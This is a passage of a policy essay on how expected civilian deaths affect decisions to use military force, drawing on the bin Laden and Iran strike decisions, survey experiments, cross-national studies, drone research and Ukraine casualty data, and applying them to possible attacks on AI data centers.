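In February 1999 bin Laden was reportedly staying near a hunting camp in the desert south of Kandahar. Missiles would have endangered fewer civilians there than in a city, and the military prepared to fire. But visitors from the United Arab Emirates were using the camp, and policymakers feared killing an Emirati prince or other senior officials. Clarke said the government called off the strike because the intelligence was dubious, though Schroen considered it very reliable. Clarke also thought the CIA was in effect offering to attack America's best counterterrorism ally in the Gulf. Bin Laden moved on while the government hesitated.

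Because the site was remote, the number of expected deaths was much less of a concern, but the presence of a few important foreigners may have been enough to prevent the attack. The same could apply to a data center far from any town if some of its staff came from a country the attacker did not want to offend.

In May 1999 CIA sources reported on bin Laden's movements around Kandahar for five days and nights. A senior military officer called the opportunity "a fat pitch, a home run" and knew of nobody at the Pentagon or the CIA who thought a strike was a bad gamble. CIA managers told their staff that the military doubted the intelligence and worried about civilian casualties. The officer said the Pentagon had been willing to strike, and that the decision not to was based on Tenet's view that the intelligence had only a 50 percent chance of being right. Tenet remembered a single uncorroborated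 source and a risk to civilians, while his deputy, who attended the crucial meeting, recalled presenting the intelligence positively.

Officials may also have been more cautious because faulty intelligence had led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month, during NATO's war against Serbia.

The best evidence comes from the June 1999 decision, because Berger wrote down his concerns at the time. Intelligence agencies believed al Qaeda was about to attack, and Clarke wanted to ask whether the United States should strike first. Berger noted that 7 to 11 families lived at Tarnak Farms, which could mean 60 to 65 casualties. He also noted that a strike might have only a "slight impact" on bin Laden and wrote, "if he responds, we're blamed". Civilian casualties, a small gain and retaliation are three of the terms in the decision rule, and all three weighed against attacking,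 so nobody can tell whether the civilian casualties alone would have been enough to prevent a strike.

The government also turned down strikes where civilian casualties were less of a concern. Clarke proposed a long campaign against al Qaeda's training camps, but the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought the camps too primitive to justify expensive missiles. Clinton and Berger worried that attacks that missed bin Laden would raise his standing and bring him recruits.

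These judgements reflected how valuable a target bin Laden seemed at the time. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001, by the government's count after the embassy bombings, and one White House official said that staff saw a threat of hundreds of casualties, not thousands. During the later war in Afghanistan, the US limit for a strike on bin Laden was reportedly 30 expected casualties. Every number that officials discussed in 1998 and 1999 was above that limit, so a strike would still have needed a senior official's approval, but few officials would probably have refused after the September attacks.

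### The strike on Iran that Trump called off

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US surveillance drone, and the United States prepared to attack three sites in response. President Trump wrote the next morning that he had asked how many people would die and that a general had told him 150. He said he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due to begin because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone" (Shear, Cooper and Schmitt, 2019, *Trump Stopped Strike on Iran Because It Was ‘Not Proportionate’*).

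Trump spoke of "people" without specifying civilians, and many of the dead might have been Iranian military personnel. The possible targets included missile batteries and radar installations, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by TheBlaze. The legal rule against excessive harm covers only civilians and compares their deaths with the military advantage of the attack, whereas Trump compared all the deaths with the provocation, which had killed nobody. His account is therefore evidence that expected deaths can matter to a president, but not necessarily that expected civilian deaths do.

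There are also reasons to doubt the account. According to Mother Jones (2019), a president would be unlikely to hear a casualty estimate only ten minutes before a strike. Trump told NBC News that he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air, according to DW's *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll* (2019). An unnamed official had told the *Times* that planes and ships were already deployed for the attack. If Trump never gave final approval, he declined to order a strike rather than stopping one at the last moment.

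Fear of a wider war explains the decision at least as well. Trump had long opposed being drawn into a conflict in the Middle East (Fortune, 2019), and Baldor and Riechmann (2019) treated his statement as the latest sign that he did not want to escalate. He also had an alternative in economic sanctions, which he was tightening. The expected 150 deaths are relevant to this explanation too, because Iran's leaders would have found it harder not to retaliate for them than for damage to an empty radar station.

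Trump's later actions give some evidence that the expected death toll was not his only reason for holding back. If it had been, he could have asked for a version of the attack that would kill fewer people, especially as he said he was "in no hurry", but no smaller air or missile strike followed. In 2026 he went to war with Iran, when planners could have foreseen far more than 150 deaths. His objection in 2019 may have been sincere, but it was about how many deaths the loss of an unmanned drone could justify, and it did not commit him to any fixed limit.

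### Decisions that leave no record

Strikes that reach a president are a poor sample of all the strikes a government considers, because planners who expect a refusal may never send the proposal up. Suppose planners look at 100 possible strikes, drop 60 because of the civilians nearby and send 40 to the president, who refuses 2 for the same reason. Concern for civilians has then stopped 62 of the 100 strikes, but someone who knows only about the president's decisions will count 2 out of 40. Donald Rumsfeld's approvals in Iraq in 2003 are hard to interpret because the records similarly leave out strikes that were dropped before they reached him.

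However, a president who refuses 2 strikes and approves 38 can announce the refusals and describe his concern for the victims. He has little reason to describe the deaths he expected from the strikes he approved. A public that hears only what he chooses to tell it could conclude that he almost always puts civilians first.

The bin Laden decisions became public because Congress and the president set up an inquiry after al Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people, and the inquiry looked for missed chances to stop the group. Without the attacks, most of the casualty estimates would probably still be secret. The published cases therefore overrepresent restraint that officials came to regret, and they can't show how often leaders hold back.

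Afterwards, the people involved also had different accounts to defend. Field officers tended to remember good intelligence and timid superiors, while the superiors tended to remember weak intelligence. Documents from the time deserve more weight than these memories. Berger's notes and Clarke's memo of January 1999 both mention civilian casualties, and neither man knew then that he would have to explain the decision to an inquiry. Officials are therefore unlikely to have invented the concern later, although the documents do not show that it was decisive.

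### Testing politicians with imaginary polls

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the situation and change one fact at a time. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) tested whether politicians respond to voters when deciding on an attack. In 2015 they contacted 288 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and 87 answered. About three-quarters had left parliament, but 43 percent had been ministers or deputy ministers, so many had been close to real decisions. Left-wing parties were overrepresented.

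In the scenario, described in the study's *Supplementary Information*, ten armed terrorists enter northern Israel through a tunnel from Lebanon, planning to take hostages. Israeli forces catch some of them, the rest escape, and several soldiers are wounded. The government is considering whether to send special forces and planes against the terrorists' bases in Lebanon, and the security establishment is divided. The politicians were randomly assigned to read either that more than 75 percent of voters wanted the attack or that more than 75 percent opposed it, and then said whether they would support the attack.

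The respondents were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and they expected a government that defied public opinion to suffer serious political damage. With only 87 respondents, small effects would have been hard to detect. If the two groups were equal in size and about half of all respondents backed the attack, the groups would have to differ by about 21 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

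The experiment shows that politicians respond to a large majority, but not that a forecast of civilian deaths would create one. Its scenario mentions possible Israeli casualties, retaliation against Israeli cities and escalation, but not Lebanese civilians. The survey experiments on voters suggest that such a forecast usually would not create a large majority, since even large increases in the expected toll lowered average support only slightly. A change that small matters most to a leader when opinion is already closely divided.

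Public opinion can also push politicians towards an attack. The researchers asked members what would happen if a government refused to fight a war that voters strongly supported, or fought one that they opposed. A leader facing an angry public after an attack on the country might see more political risk in sparing civilians than in killing them.

Voters also influence these decisions through elections. Tomz and colleagues asked citizens in Israel and the United States to compare imaginary parties or candidates with randomly varied policies and backgrounds. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. Some restraint may therefore depend on whom voters elect, before anyone estimates the deaths from a particular strike.

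### How far officers and legal experts disagree

To judge whether an expected death toll is acceptable, leaders usually ask military and legal advisers. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether such people would give similar answers. They surveyed 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. Each read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

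The researchers looked at whether people agreed, responded to the relevant facts and resisted bias. Unlike the ordinary citizens, the experts and officers responded well to those facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on how many deaths were acceptable. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could help them find the number of casualties permitted for a given military value, but "they couldn't".

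Disagreement on this scale gives considerable power to whoever picks the advisers. Suppose three lawyers would accept 5, 20 and 100 civilian deaths for the same target, and planners expect 40. A leader who needs only one lawyer's approval can go ahead, but one who needs all three cannot. The law and the forecast are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the approval procedure. In December 1998 officials disagreed about the forecast too, with Zinni expecting about twice as many casualties as the Joint Staff's intelligence officer.

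The legal scholar Amichai Cohen concluded from the study that the law should concentrate on how forces prepare an attack and investigate it afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article on the results, expresses doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on acceptable numbers and proposes an approach based on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it shows. Neither approach would give a leader a numerical limit on civilian deaths. Quist reports in *The Problem with Proportionality in War* that Cohen and the psychologist Paul Slovic have also warned that gut instinct can cut these deliberations short. A single adviser might therefore be inconsistent from one day to the next.

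Israeli officers in the study tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. In October 2023, three years after the study appeared, the Israeli military reportedly issued an order within hours of a devastating attack that sharply loosened its limits on civilian deaths. The officers surveyed may not have written or used that order, but their peacetime answers would have been a poor guide to it.

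### Canceling a strike or changing it

Expected deaths contributed to decisions to cancel strikes in 1998, 1999 and 2019, but civilian deaths were not clearly the sole reason in any of these cases. In each one, officials also doubted the intelligence, saw little to gain or feared the consequences. Expected deaths probably mattered most when the argument for attacking was already weak, as the decision rule predicts.

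Changes to strikes are easier to trace to concern for civilians than decisions not to strike. Clinton removed the tannery from the target list but attacked other targets the same day. In Basra in 2003, US commanders insisted on smaller bombs and let the attack on Ali Hassan al-Majid proceed. In Pakistan, most of the fall in civilian deaths after July 2011 came from less deadly strikes rather than fewer strikes. This evidence suggests that expected deaths alter attacks more often than they prevent them, though missing records make the exact proportion impossible to calculate. Presidents face more of the yes-or-no decisions because planners have usually considered other times, weapons and aimpoints before asking them.

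Bin Laden was also unusually hard to attack carefully because he could leave a building within an hour, so waiting for a quieter moment usually meant losing him. Since a data center can't move, an attacker could watch it for weeks, learn when the fewest people were inside and aim at the power supply instead of the offices. Concern for civilians would then be less likely to make the attacker leave the site alone. But if the attacker believed that the rival's AI project was days from succeeding, officials would have little time to make the strike less deadly. They would have to decide, as Berger did over al Shifa, whether they could live with having spared the target if the worst fears about it were true.

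## Which governments are restrained, and in which wars

Most of the evidence on restraint comes from the United States, Britain and Israel, but an attack on an American AI campus would more likely come from China or Russia. Their leaders do not face competitive elections, and their armed forces publish little about how they choose targets. If restraint comes mainly from voters, a free press and military lawyers, it should be weaker there. Political scientists have tested part of this idea by comparing how different kinds of states treated enemy civilians in past wars.

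### Deliberate and incidental deaths

These comparisons mostly cover deliberate killing, such as starving a city until it surrenders. Deaths in an attack on a data center would usually be incidental, because the attacker would be trying to destroy the machines and would only accept the deaths of people nearby. In the rule G > M + R + C, a state counts incidental deaths towards the cost, C, but counts the deaths of civilians it kills on purpose towards the gain, G.

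The evidence on deliberate killing is still useful, because a state willing to kill civilians on purpose is unlikely to spare a valuable target to protect civilians nearby. But a state that never targets civilians can still kill thousands of them in attacks on other targets. In *Tallying Collateral Damage*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter proposed a minimum count of such deaths, which adds up the civilians killed in every interstate war by states that had not intentionally targeted them. She calls the count very conservative. It excludes all incidental deaths caused by states that also killed civilians on purpose.

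States sometimes kill civilians to damage an enemy's war production, and Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists to slow Iran's program. A government that feared a rival's AI project might also see its researchers as targets, and then the prospect of killing them would not restrain it. Moving the project's data center would do little to protect these researchers, because many of them work in city offices.

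### What the cross-national studies found

*Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) covers 147 wars, including guerrilla wars within states. Guerrillas are hard to defeat directly and often rely on local people for supplies, so governments have an incentive to attack the population instead. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) and *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) cover only wars between states.

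| Study | Wars | Outcome | What went with more killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentino and colleagues (2004) | 147 wars, 1945–2000 | Whether a mass killing took place | Guerrilla war, especially when the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime |
| Valentino and colleagues (2006) | Interstate wars, 1900–2003 | Number of civilians killed intentionally | Attrition or counterinsurgency, expansive war aims, long wars |
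| Downes (2006) | Interstate wars, 1816–2003 | Whether a state targeted civilians | Long wars of attrition, plans to annex territory |

The researchers used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much one factor matters when the other measured factors stay the same. In the 2006 study by Valentino and colleagues, one factor was the share of a war that each side spent on attrition or guerrilla fighting. The Boers, for example, fought the British conventionally from October 1899 and as guerrillas from July 1900 to May 1902, so their share was 70 percent. The findings held when the researchers left out the world wars, which could easily have dominated the results.

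Regression cannot establish causation, because attacks on civilians may result from long wars and may also prolong them by making the victims' side less willing to settle. Researchers also have to judge from historical sources which deaths were intentional, and governments rarely admit intent.

Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that had not. This was true even of democracies and of wars in which both sides had signed. The result concerns only intentional killing, so treaties could still reduce incidental deaths, for instance by giving a military lawyer grounds to object to a particular bomb.

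### How desperation weakens restraint

Downes argues that a long war of attrition with heavy casualties makes a government increasingly anxious to win and to reduce its own losses. Attacking civilians seems to serve both aims, since it may force the enemy to give up without another bloody offensive. His main example is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which was meant to starve an enemy that Britain could not quickly defeat on the battlefield.

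Downes found a separate motive for targeting civilians in wars of conquest. A state that wants to annex territory may kill or drive out the people who live there because they could threaten its troops now and rebel later. This motive would rarely apply to an attack on a data center, since the attacker would not want the land.

In the invented data center example, desperation can weaken restraint even if the attacker cares about civilians as much as before. The chance of a strike on the site beside the town was 35 percent, but it would have been 45 percent if the attacker had ignored the 40 expected deaths. Concern for civilians therefore prevented more than a fifth of the strikes that would otherwise have taken place.

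If the attacker is losing a war and the gain from destroying the site rises from 100 units to 200, the chance of a strike is 85 percent. It would be 95 percent if the attacker ignored the deaths, so concern for civilians prevents only about one in ten of the strikes that would otherwise occur. Above a gain of 230, the attacker strikes even if it expects the heaviest retaliation in the example, 200, and the 40 deaths don't affect its decision. A desperate government may also care less about each foreign death, which would make restraint disappear at a lower gain.

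### Whether democracy makes a difference

Democracies could be expected to kill either fewer civilians or more. Their citizens may believe that killing civilians is wrong and vote out leaders who do it. But voters also punish leaders who lose wars or get too many soldiers killed, and a leader might attack enemy civilians to avoid both.

Valentino and colleagues found no sign that a state's type of government explained how many civilians it intentionally killed in interstate wars. But in *Restraint or Propellant?* (2007), which covers the same period, Downes found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. Killing on this scale is rare in wars between states, so a few campaigns, such as the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan, may account for much of the difference. He also found that democracies killed about as many noncombatants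 as autocracies did in wars of attrition, and perhaps more.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured killing. Valentino and colleagues note that their results differ in places from those in Downes's 2006 article, which recorded only whether a state had victimized civilians, while they estimated the number of deaths. If six of ten democracies deliberately killed 1,000 civilians each and three of ten autocracies killed 2,000 each, democracies would be twice as likely to target civilians, but both groups would have killed 6,000. Downes also left out states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians, whereas Valentino and colleagues included them and tried to allow for differences in military power.

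Research on repression and mass killing within states more often finds that democracy reduces such violence, although the political scientist Matthew Krain found no consistent relationship between regime type and genocide. A government's own citizens and their relatives can vote against it, unlike the staff of a foreign data center that it attacks.

In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that democracies avoided targeting civilians in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they could quickly beat much weaker enemies without doing so. He is less sure that they would hold back against a stronger opponent. Much of the American evidence on restraint comes from wars and strikes against weaker enemies, so it may overstate how careful the United States would be in a war with China.

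China and Russia might still take less care than the United States to avoid incidental civilian deaths. Two governments could be equally willing to starve an enemy city in a desperate war but differ greatly in how carefully they choose bombs for routine strikes.

### Pressure from allies and trading partners

Governments that do not answer to voters may still fear losing allies and trade. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (Appel and Prorok 2018) tests whether this fear restrains them, using interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. It found that states killed fewer civilians when countries that had ratified treaties against targeting civilians were more prominent among their allies and trading partners. Whether a state has ratified these treaties itself may therefore matter less than whether the countries it depends on have done so.

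States with such partners may also differ from other states in ways the researchers could not measure. If the relationship is causal, though, China has a reason for restraint even without elections, because its economy depends heavily on foreign trade. A government that feared for its survival might still risk sanctions.

### Surveys in four democracies

Several studies suggest that the American public will accept very large numbers of foreign deaths to protect its own troops. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), tested whether Americans were unusual with a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to support using nuclear weapons or targeting civilians, followed by the French and Americans, who were about equally willing, and then the British.

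In all four countries, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons when they would work better than conventional ones, but support fell as the number of incidental civilian deaths rose. Few people seemed to treat the ban on targeting civilians as absolute. Those who valued their compatriots' lives more than foreigners', or who wanted retribution, tended to be more hawkish.

In *Inconstant Care*, Dill and colleagues link Israelis' greater willingness to shift danger from soldiers to foreign civilians partly to a stronger belief that Israeli soldiers have not consented to risk their lives. Israel conscripts most of its soldiers. Russia also uses conscription, so similar beliefs might matter there.

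### How little anyone knows about China

These surveys have no close counterpart in China or Russia. Answers to similar surveys there would be hard to interpret, because people may not tell a stranger that they oppose a war their government supports. Even honest answers would be less useful for predicting what the government would do, because Russian and Chinese leaders can suppress reports of civilian deaths and are hard for voters to remove.

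Past behavior is a better guide to Russia than to China. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its present leaders have never had to approve a large air campaign. Outsiders have no Chinese record comparable to the notes that Sandy Berger, the US national security adviser, made in 1999 about the families living at Tarnak Farms, Osama bin Laden's compound in Afghanistan. They do not know what casualty estimates Chinese planners would prepare, whether a high estimate would require approval from someone more senior, or how it would affect Xi Jinping's decision.

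The cross-national studies are a reason not to rely on regime type alone when judging how much expected civilian casualties would restrain a government. This matters for MAIM because much of the discussion concerns China and the United States. Chinese leaders might care little about American civilians because they face no elections, or they might be unusually cautious because they have little experience of war and a lot of trade to lose. The studies cannot show which of these views is right.

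### Civilian deaths in the Russia–Ukraine war

Russia's war in Ukraine has most of the features associated with deliberate killing of civilians. It is a war of attrition, and Russia has tried to annex territory. By December 2026 it had lasted almost eight times as long as the median war in the 2006 study by Valentino and colleagues, which lasted 223 days.

In *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026, a combined total 95 percent higher than in October 2025. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) reported that more civilians died in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, which the mission had called the deadliest year for civilians since 2022.

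*У жовтні 2026 року російські атаки забрали життя щонайменше 372 цивільних* (h.ua, 2026) gives UN figures for October by weapon. The last row is the total minus the figures for the listed weapons.

| Weapon | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 |
| Guided aerial bombs | 92 | 331 |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 |
| Other causes | 35 | 162 |

These figures do not show which deaths the attackers intended. The operator of a short-range drone can often see the target through a camera, so when the drone hits a civilian, it is harder to believe that the harm was incidental. A long-range missile that hits apartments may have been aimed at them or at a factory beside them.

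Attacks on energy sites are the closest comparison to an attack on a data center. h.ua reports that these attacks also increased, causing cuts in electricity, heat and water. Workers and neighbors who die in such a strike may be incidental victims. But if the attacker wants to cut off heat so that the population will press for surrender, the suffering is intended even though the target is a transformer. Counts by weapon also leave out people who die later because they lost heat or medical care.

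After more than four years of war, Russian commanders know that their long-range weapons regularly kill civilians, and they have kept using them. From January to October 2026, the UN recorded 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured. Casualties were 63 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, and deaths were 39 percent higher. This increase suggests that foreseeable civilian deaths, even at this level, have not been enough to stop the attacks. It does not prove that Russia became less restrained, because Russia could have fired more weapons while taking the same care with each.

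The UN recorded far fewer casualties in Russian-occupied territory, with 12 civilians killed and 18 injured in October. Ukrainian attacks probably caused many of them. The UN's totals for Ukraine leave out people killed inside Russia, where Ukraine has attacked oil refineries and other economic targets, so they don't fully compare the two sides. The gap within Ukraine also doesn't reflect restraint alone, because Russia has more missiles and heavy bombs. But Ukraine depends on Western weapons and money, which gives it a strong reason to avoid killing civilians. Both countries have kept attacking economic targets, including data centers.

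### When a government fears for its survival

Under MAIM, a state would bomb a data center only if it believed that a rival was close to dominating it and that sabotage by other means had failed or would take too long. Such a government would be desperate in much the sense that Downes describes. Restraint would therefore be weakest when a state was most likely to carry out the threat. Israel loosened its limits within hours of the October 2023 attack, which suggests how quickly restraint can weaken when leaders believe that their country's existence is at stake.

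The comparison with a war of attrition is inexact because Downes's desperate governments had already lost many soldiers and could see that they were not winning, whereas a government worried about a rival's AI would be acting on a forecast. Its advisers might disagree about how close the rival was, as American officials disagreed about where bin Laden was sleeping. Such doubt would make civilian deaths more likely to affect the decision.

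A state at peace has more reasons to hold back than one already at war. It still has trade and alliances to lose, its public has no war dead to avenge, and killing foreign civilians could start a war it hopes to avoid. It would also have time to plan its strikes, and Dill and colleagues note that planned air operations rarely kill many civilians, unlike urgent strikes to help troops under fire.

The cross-national studies cannot measure this peacetime restraint because they include only states that went to war. They omit governments that considered an attack but stayed at peace because they expected too many civilian deaths. The American decisions not to strike bin Laden in 1998 and 1999, or Iran in 2019, are better evidence. But the United States was also not in a major war in August 1998, when it destroyed the al Shifa plant in Khartoum, partly because officials feared the consequences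 of sparing it.

Expected civilian deaths would probably restrain a government most in peacetime if a rival's AI project still seemed years from success. The government could wait, try sabotage or negotiate, and a forecast of 40 civilian deaths from an attack would be a good reason to do so. If it became convinced that the rival was only days from success, it would have much less reason to let those deaths stop it, even in peacetime.

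## What happens to the use of force when expected civilian deaths rise or fall

Building an AI campus in a remote area would lower the civilian deaths an attacker expects while leaving the campus just as valuable a target. No past case matches this exactly, but armed drones, plans for nuclear strikes on missile silos, human shields and the recent US strikes on boats each resemble it in part. It is hard to draw lessons from these cases because whatever spares civilians often makes the attack safer for the attacker too, and either change could make a strike more likely.

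The invented data center example shows how easily an observer could confuse the effect of fewer expected civilian deaths with the effect of greater safety for the attacker. The strike on the site beside the town had a 35 percent chance when the attacker counted 10 units against it on military grounds and 20 for civilian deaths. Suppose the attacker gets a drone that cuts the first figure to 2, because no pilot is at risk, and the second to 2, because it is more precise. The chance of a strike rises to 48 percent. Of those 13 points, 9 come from the lower civilian toll and 4 from the attacker's own safety, but someone who saw only the total increase could not separate them. Building the data center far from the town would add only the 9 points, because it would lower the civilian toll without making the attacker safer.

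### Why cheaper force might be easier to choose

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, describe the claim in terms of bargaining. Two governments in a dispute can settle or fight, and each compares the settlements on offer with what it would gain from fighting, minus its expected losses. When both expect heavy losses, they prefer a wide range of settlements to war. If one government's expected losses fall, it will reject some settlements it used to accept. Nuclear weapons widened the range of acceptable settlements by making war ruinous, and drones could narrow it.

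Drones reduce the risk to both a state's own forces and civilians. Their operators may sit thousands of miles from the battlefield, so shooting down a drone does not kill them. Operators can also watch a target for hours, wait until bystanders leave and fire a fairly small missile. With older weapons, states often had to choose between protecting their own forces and sparing civilians.

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps call the result a moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where policyholders may take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. A country that fights with drones likewise passes the danger to foreigners and may become more willing to fight. Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun predict that drones will make small wars easier to start but large ones less likely, because drones help states avoid cycles of escalation.

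These arguments mostly concern the attacker's safety. When Serb forces in Bosnia shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady in 1995, his six days in hiding became a major news story. A Predator drone shot down there two months later attracted much less attention. The difference is strong evidence that Americans value their own pilots, but it doesn't show how much they value foreign civilians.

### Experiments that separate pilots from bystanders

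Walsh and Schulzke ran several survey experiments to test which advantage of drones matters to the American public. In one, a representative sample of 1,000 adults read about a planned attack on al Qaeda camps in Yemen by drones, piloted aircraft or paratroopers. The odds that a respondent would give the plan the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones, after adjusting for differences such as age and party. Respondents supported drones and piloted aircraft equally. They expected more American casualties from the ground attack, but they did not expect drones to kill fewer civilians. The preference for drones over paratroopers in this experiment therefore probably reflects concern for American troops.

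In another experiment, respondents rated ten attack plans that varied in several ways. Support fell more when a plan carried a high chance of civilian casualties than when it used ground troops instead of drones. The researchers concluded that the choice of weapon could not decide whether a majority backed an attack unless opinion was already closely divided.

Their 2013 experiment comes closest to isolating expected civilian deaths. Respondents read about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts near homes in Pakistan. Each version described the weapon and gave the civilian share of deaths in similar attacks the year before. When the aircraft was piloted, its crew was always out of the insurgents' reach. After giving their opinion of the plan, all respondents learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

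| Weapon | Civilian share of earlier deaths | Opinion of the plan (1 = strongly approve, 4 = strongly disapprove) | Change in satisfaction after civilians died (five-point scale) | Average compensation favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise missiles from a drone | 3% | 2.36 | −0.63 | about $30,300 |
| Precise missiles from a piloted aircraft | 3% | 2.32 | −0.59 | about $26,600 |
| Bombs from a piloted aircraft | 35% | 3.01 | +0.09 | about $27,700 |
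| Bombs from a piloted aircraft | 50% | 3.14 | +0.09 | about $27,300 |

Removing the pilot made no clear difference to approval of the plan. Replacing bombs with precise missiles, with the crews safe either way, raised approval by about 0.7 points on a four-point scale. This is good evidence that people will support an attack more readily when they expect it to harm fewer civilians, even if it is no safer for their own side. But the respondents were online volunteers, and some may have assumed that accurate missiles would also be more likely to kill the insurgents.

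The effect Walsh and Schulzke found looks much larger than those Johns and Davies found when they raised a death toll from 100 to 3,000. This may be because Walsh and Schulzke gave respondents a proportion rather than a total. If half of those killed in earlier attacks were civilians, the attacker sounds careless, whatever the total. A strike on a commercial data center in the desert might kill only four people, all of them civilians. People who react to the proportion would find that strike no easier to accept than one that killed 40 civilians in a town.

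### Whether a promise of precision makes people less forgiving

Civilian deaths disappoint people more when they had reason to expect none. Such deaths lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points among respondents who had read about precise missiles, but did not lower it among those who had read about bombs. Walsh and Schulzke attribute this to counterfactual thinking. When an operator could see the target and call off the missile, people can easily imagine an outcome in which no innocent person died. A bomb dropped from high altitude leaves fewer obvious chances to avoid those deaths.

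However, a fall in satisfaction does not necessarily mean that people were less forgiving. Those who expected a strike without civilian deaths began with a better opinion of the plan, so their satisfaction had more room to drop and may have ended up no lower than that of people who expected deaths from the start. The question about compensation is a better test because all respondents answered it after learning the same outcome. Those who had read about drones favored paying victims' families roughly $3,000 more than those who had read about bombs. The researchers had told everyone that the average suggestion was $20,000, which probably made the answers more similar. But people who had read about precise missiles from piloted aircraft did not show the same increase in generosity, and the drone group was no more supportive of an apology than the groups that had read about bombs.

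Promising that a strike will be precise seems to raise public support beforehand and add some disappointment afterwards if the strike is less precise than promised. That disappointment could make leaders more careful about the next strike, especially if each success leads the public to expect another. The risk of disappointment does less to prevent the first strike, because a leader who trusts the forecast does not expect to disappoint the public.

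In another experiment, on drone strikes in Yemen, respondents' support fell when US forces could not be sure that all the victims would be combatants. This uncertainty affected support more than whether the insurgents had attacked the United States or only planned attacks within Yemen. Telling respondents that the strikes would violate international law lowered support further, but telling them that experts disagreed about the law had no consistent effect.

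### Testing the moral hazard

If drones make people careless about using force, people should support a drone strike even when a peaceful option would work. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about militants threatening a bridge that Iraqi troops were defending. In the story, the United States planned to help with drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. In half of the versions, the defense secretary called the decision easy because the alternatives, such as flying in more Iraqi troops, were unlikely to work. In the other half, he called it difficult because the alternatives probably would work.

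Having another good way to save the bridge made respondents 10 to 20 percent less likely to support the attack, whichever weapon it involved. The drop was largest for ground troops but similar for drones, so people did not ignore the alternative just because the attack would use drones.

This is evidence against moral hazard among voters, but Kaag and Kreps also worry about officials, who can order a strike before most voters have heard of the place being attacked. The story also did not vary the number of civilians at risk. The result shows that making an attack safer for Americans does not stop the public from wanting an alternative, but it leaves open whether making it safer for foreign civilians would.

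### Whether drones led to more strikes

The record in Pakistan gives some support to both sides. The United States began drone strikes there in 2004 and launched no more than four a year before 2008. It carried out about 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010, according to figures Walsh and Schulzke collected. Drones had been available throughout, but in 2008 the rule on targets changed to allow attacks on unidentified groups of armed men who behaved like militants, provided that no civilians were nearby. Strikes fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012 as officials tightened their procedures.

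Drones alone therefore did not determine how often the United States attacked, but they may have made the large increase possible. In lecture slides arguing that drones lower the threshold for using force, Kreps points to more than 500 American strikes outside recognized battlefields after September 2001 and asks whether the United States would have sent special forces or F-16s on 500 such missions. It probably would not have, though it might have sent them on some. A count of drone strikes doesn't show how many attacks happened only because drones were available, since it includes attacks that would otherwise have been made with another weapon.

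Drones offer a smaller advantage in conflicts between states. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, argue that drones will not be decisive there because air defenses can shoot them down. They expect governments to keep using drones against terrorists and domestic opponents. Fuhrmann also suggests that drones may promote peace to some degree by letting states watch contested borders and worry less about surprise moves, according to CISAC's *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*. This evidence suggests that the Pakistani experience is a poor guide to an attack on a major power, which could defend its data centers and hit back, but it does not show that drones left the overall frequency of force unchanged.

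### Missile silos in farmland

Unlike drone strikes, planned nuclear attacks on missile silos would expose the attacker to terrible retaliation however few civilians they killed. The argument over civilian casualties was therefore mostly separate from the attacker's own safety. The silos were also far from major cities.

In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted the president to have nuclear options smaller than an all-out attack. He argued in part that the Soviet Union might strike only American military targets, and he told senators that an attack on the missile silos would kill about 800,000 people. A full nuclear war was expected to kill many tens of millions.

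Outside experts whom Congress asked to review the work found the estimate much too low. It assumed that people downwind would make good use of shelters, and that the Soviet attack would be lighter than one that could be confident of destroying the missiles. When the Pentagon changed assumptions like these, its highest estimates rose to around 20 million. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that between 2 million and 20 million people would die in the first 30 days.

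Most of the difference came from fallout. A nuclear weapon that explodes at ground level sucks up soil and makes it radioactive, and the wind sometimes carries that soil hundreds of miles before it falls. Placing the silos in farmland therefore protected cities from the blast but not from the fallout. Conventional missiles fired at a data center would not produce fallout, so distance should protect people more reliably than it did with the silos.

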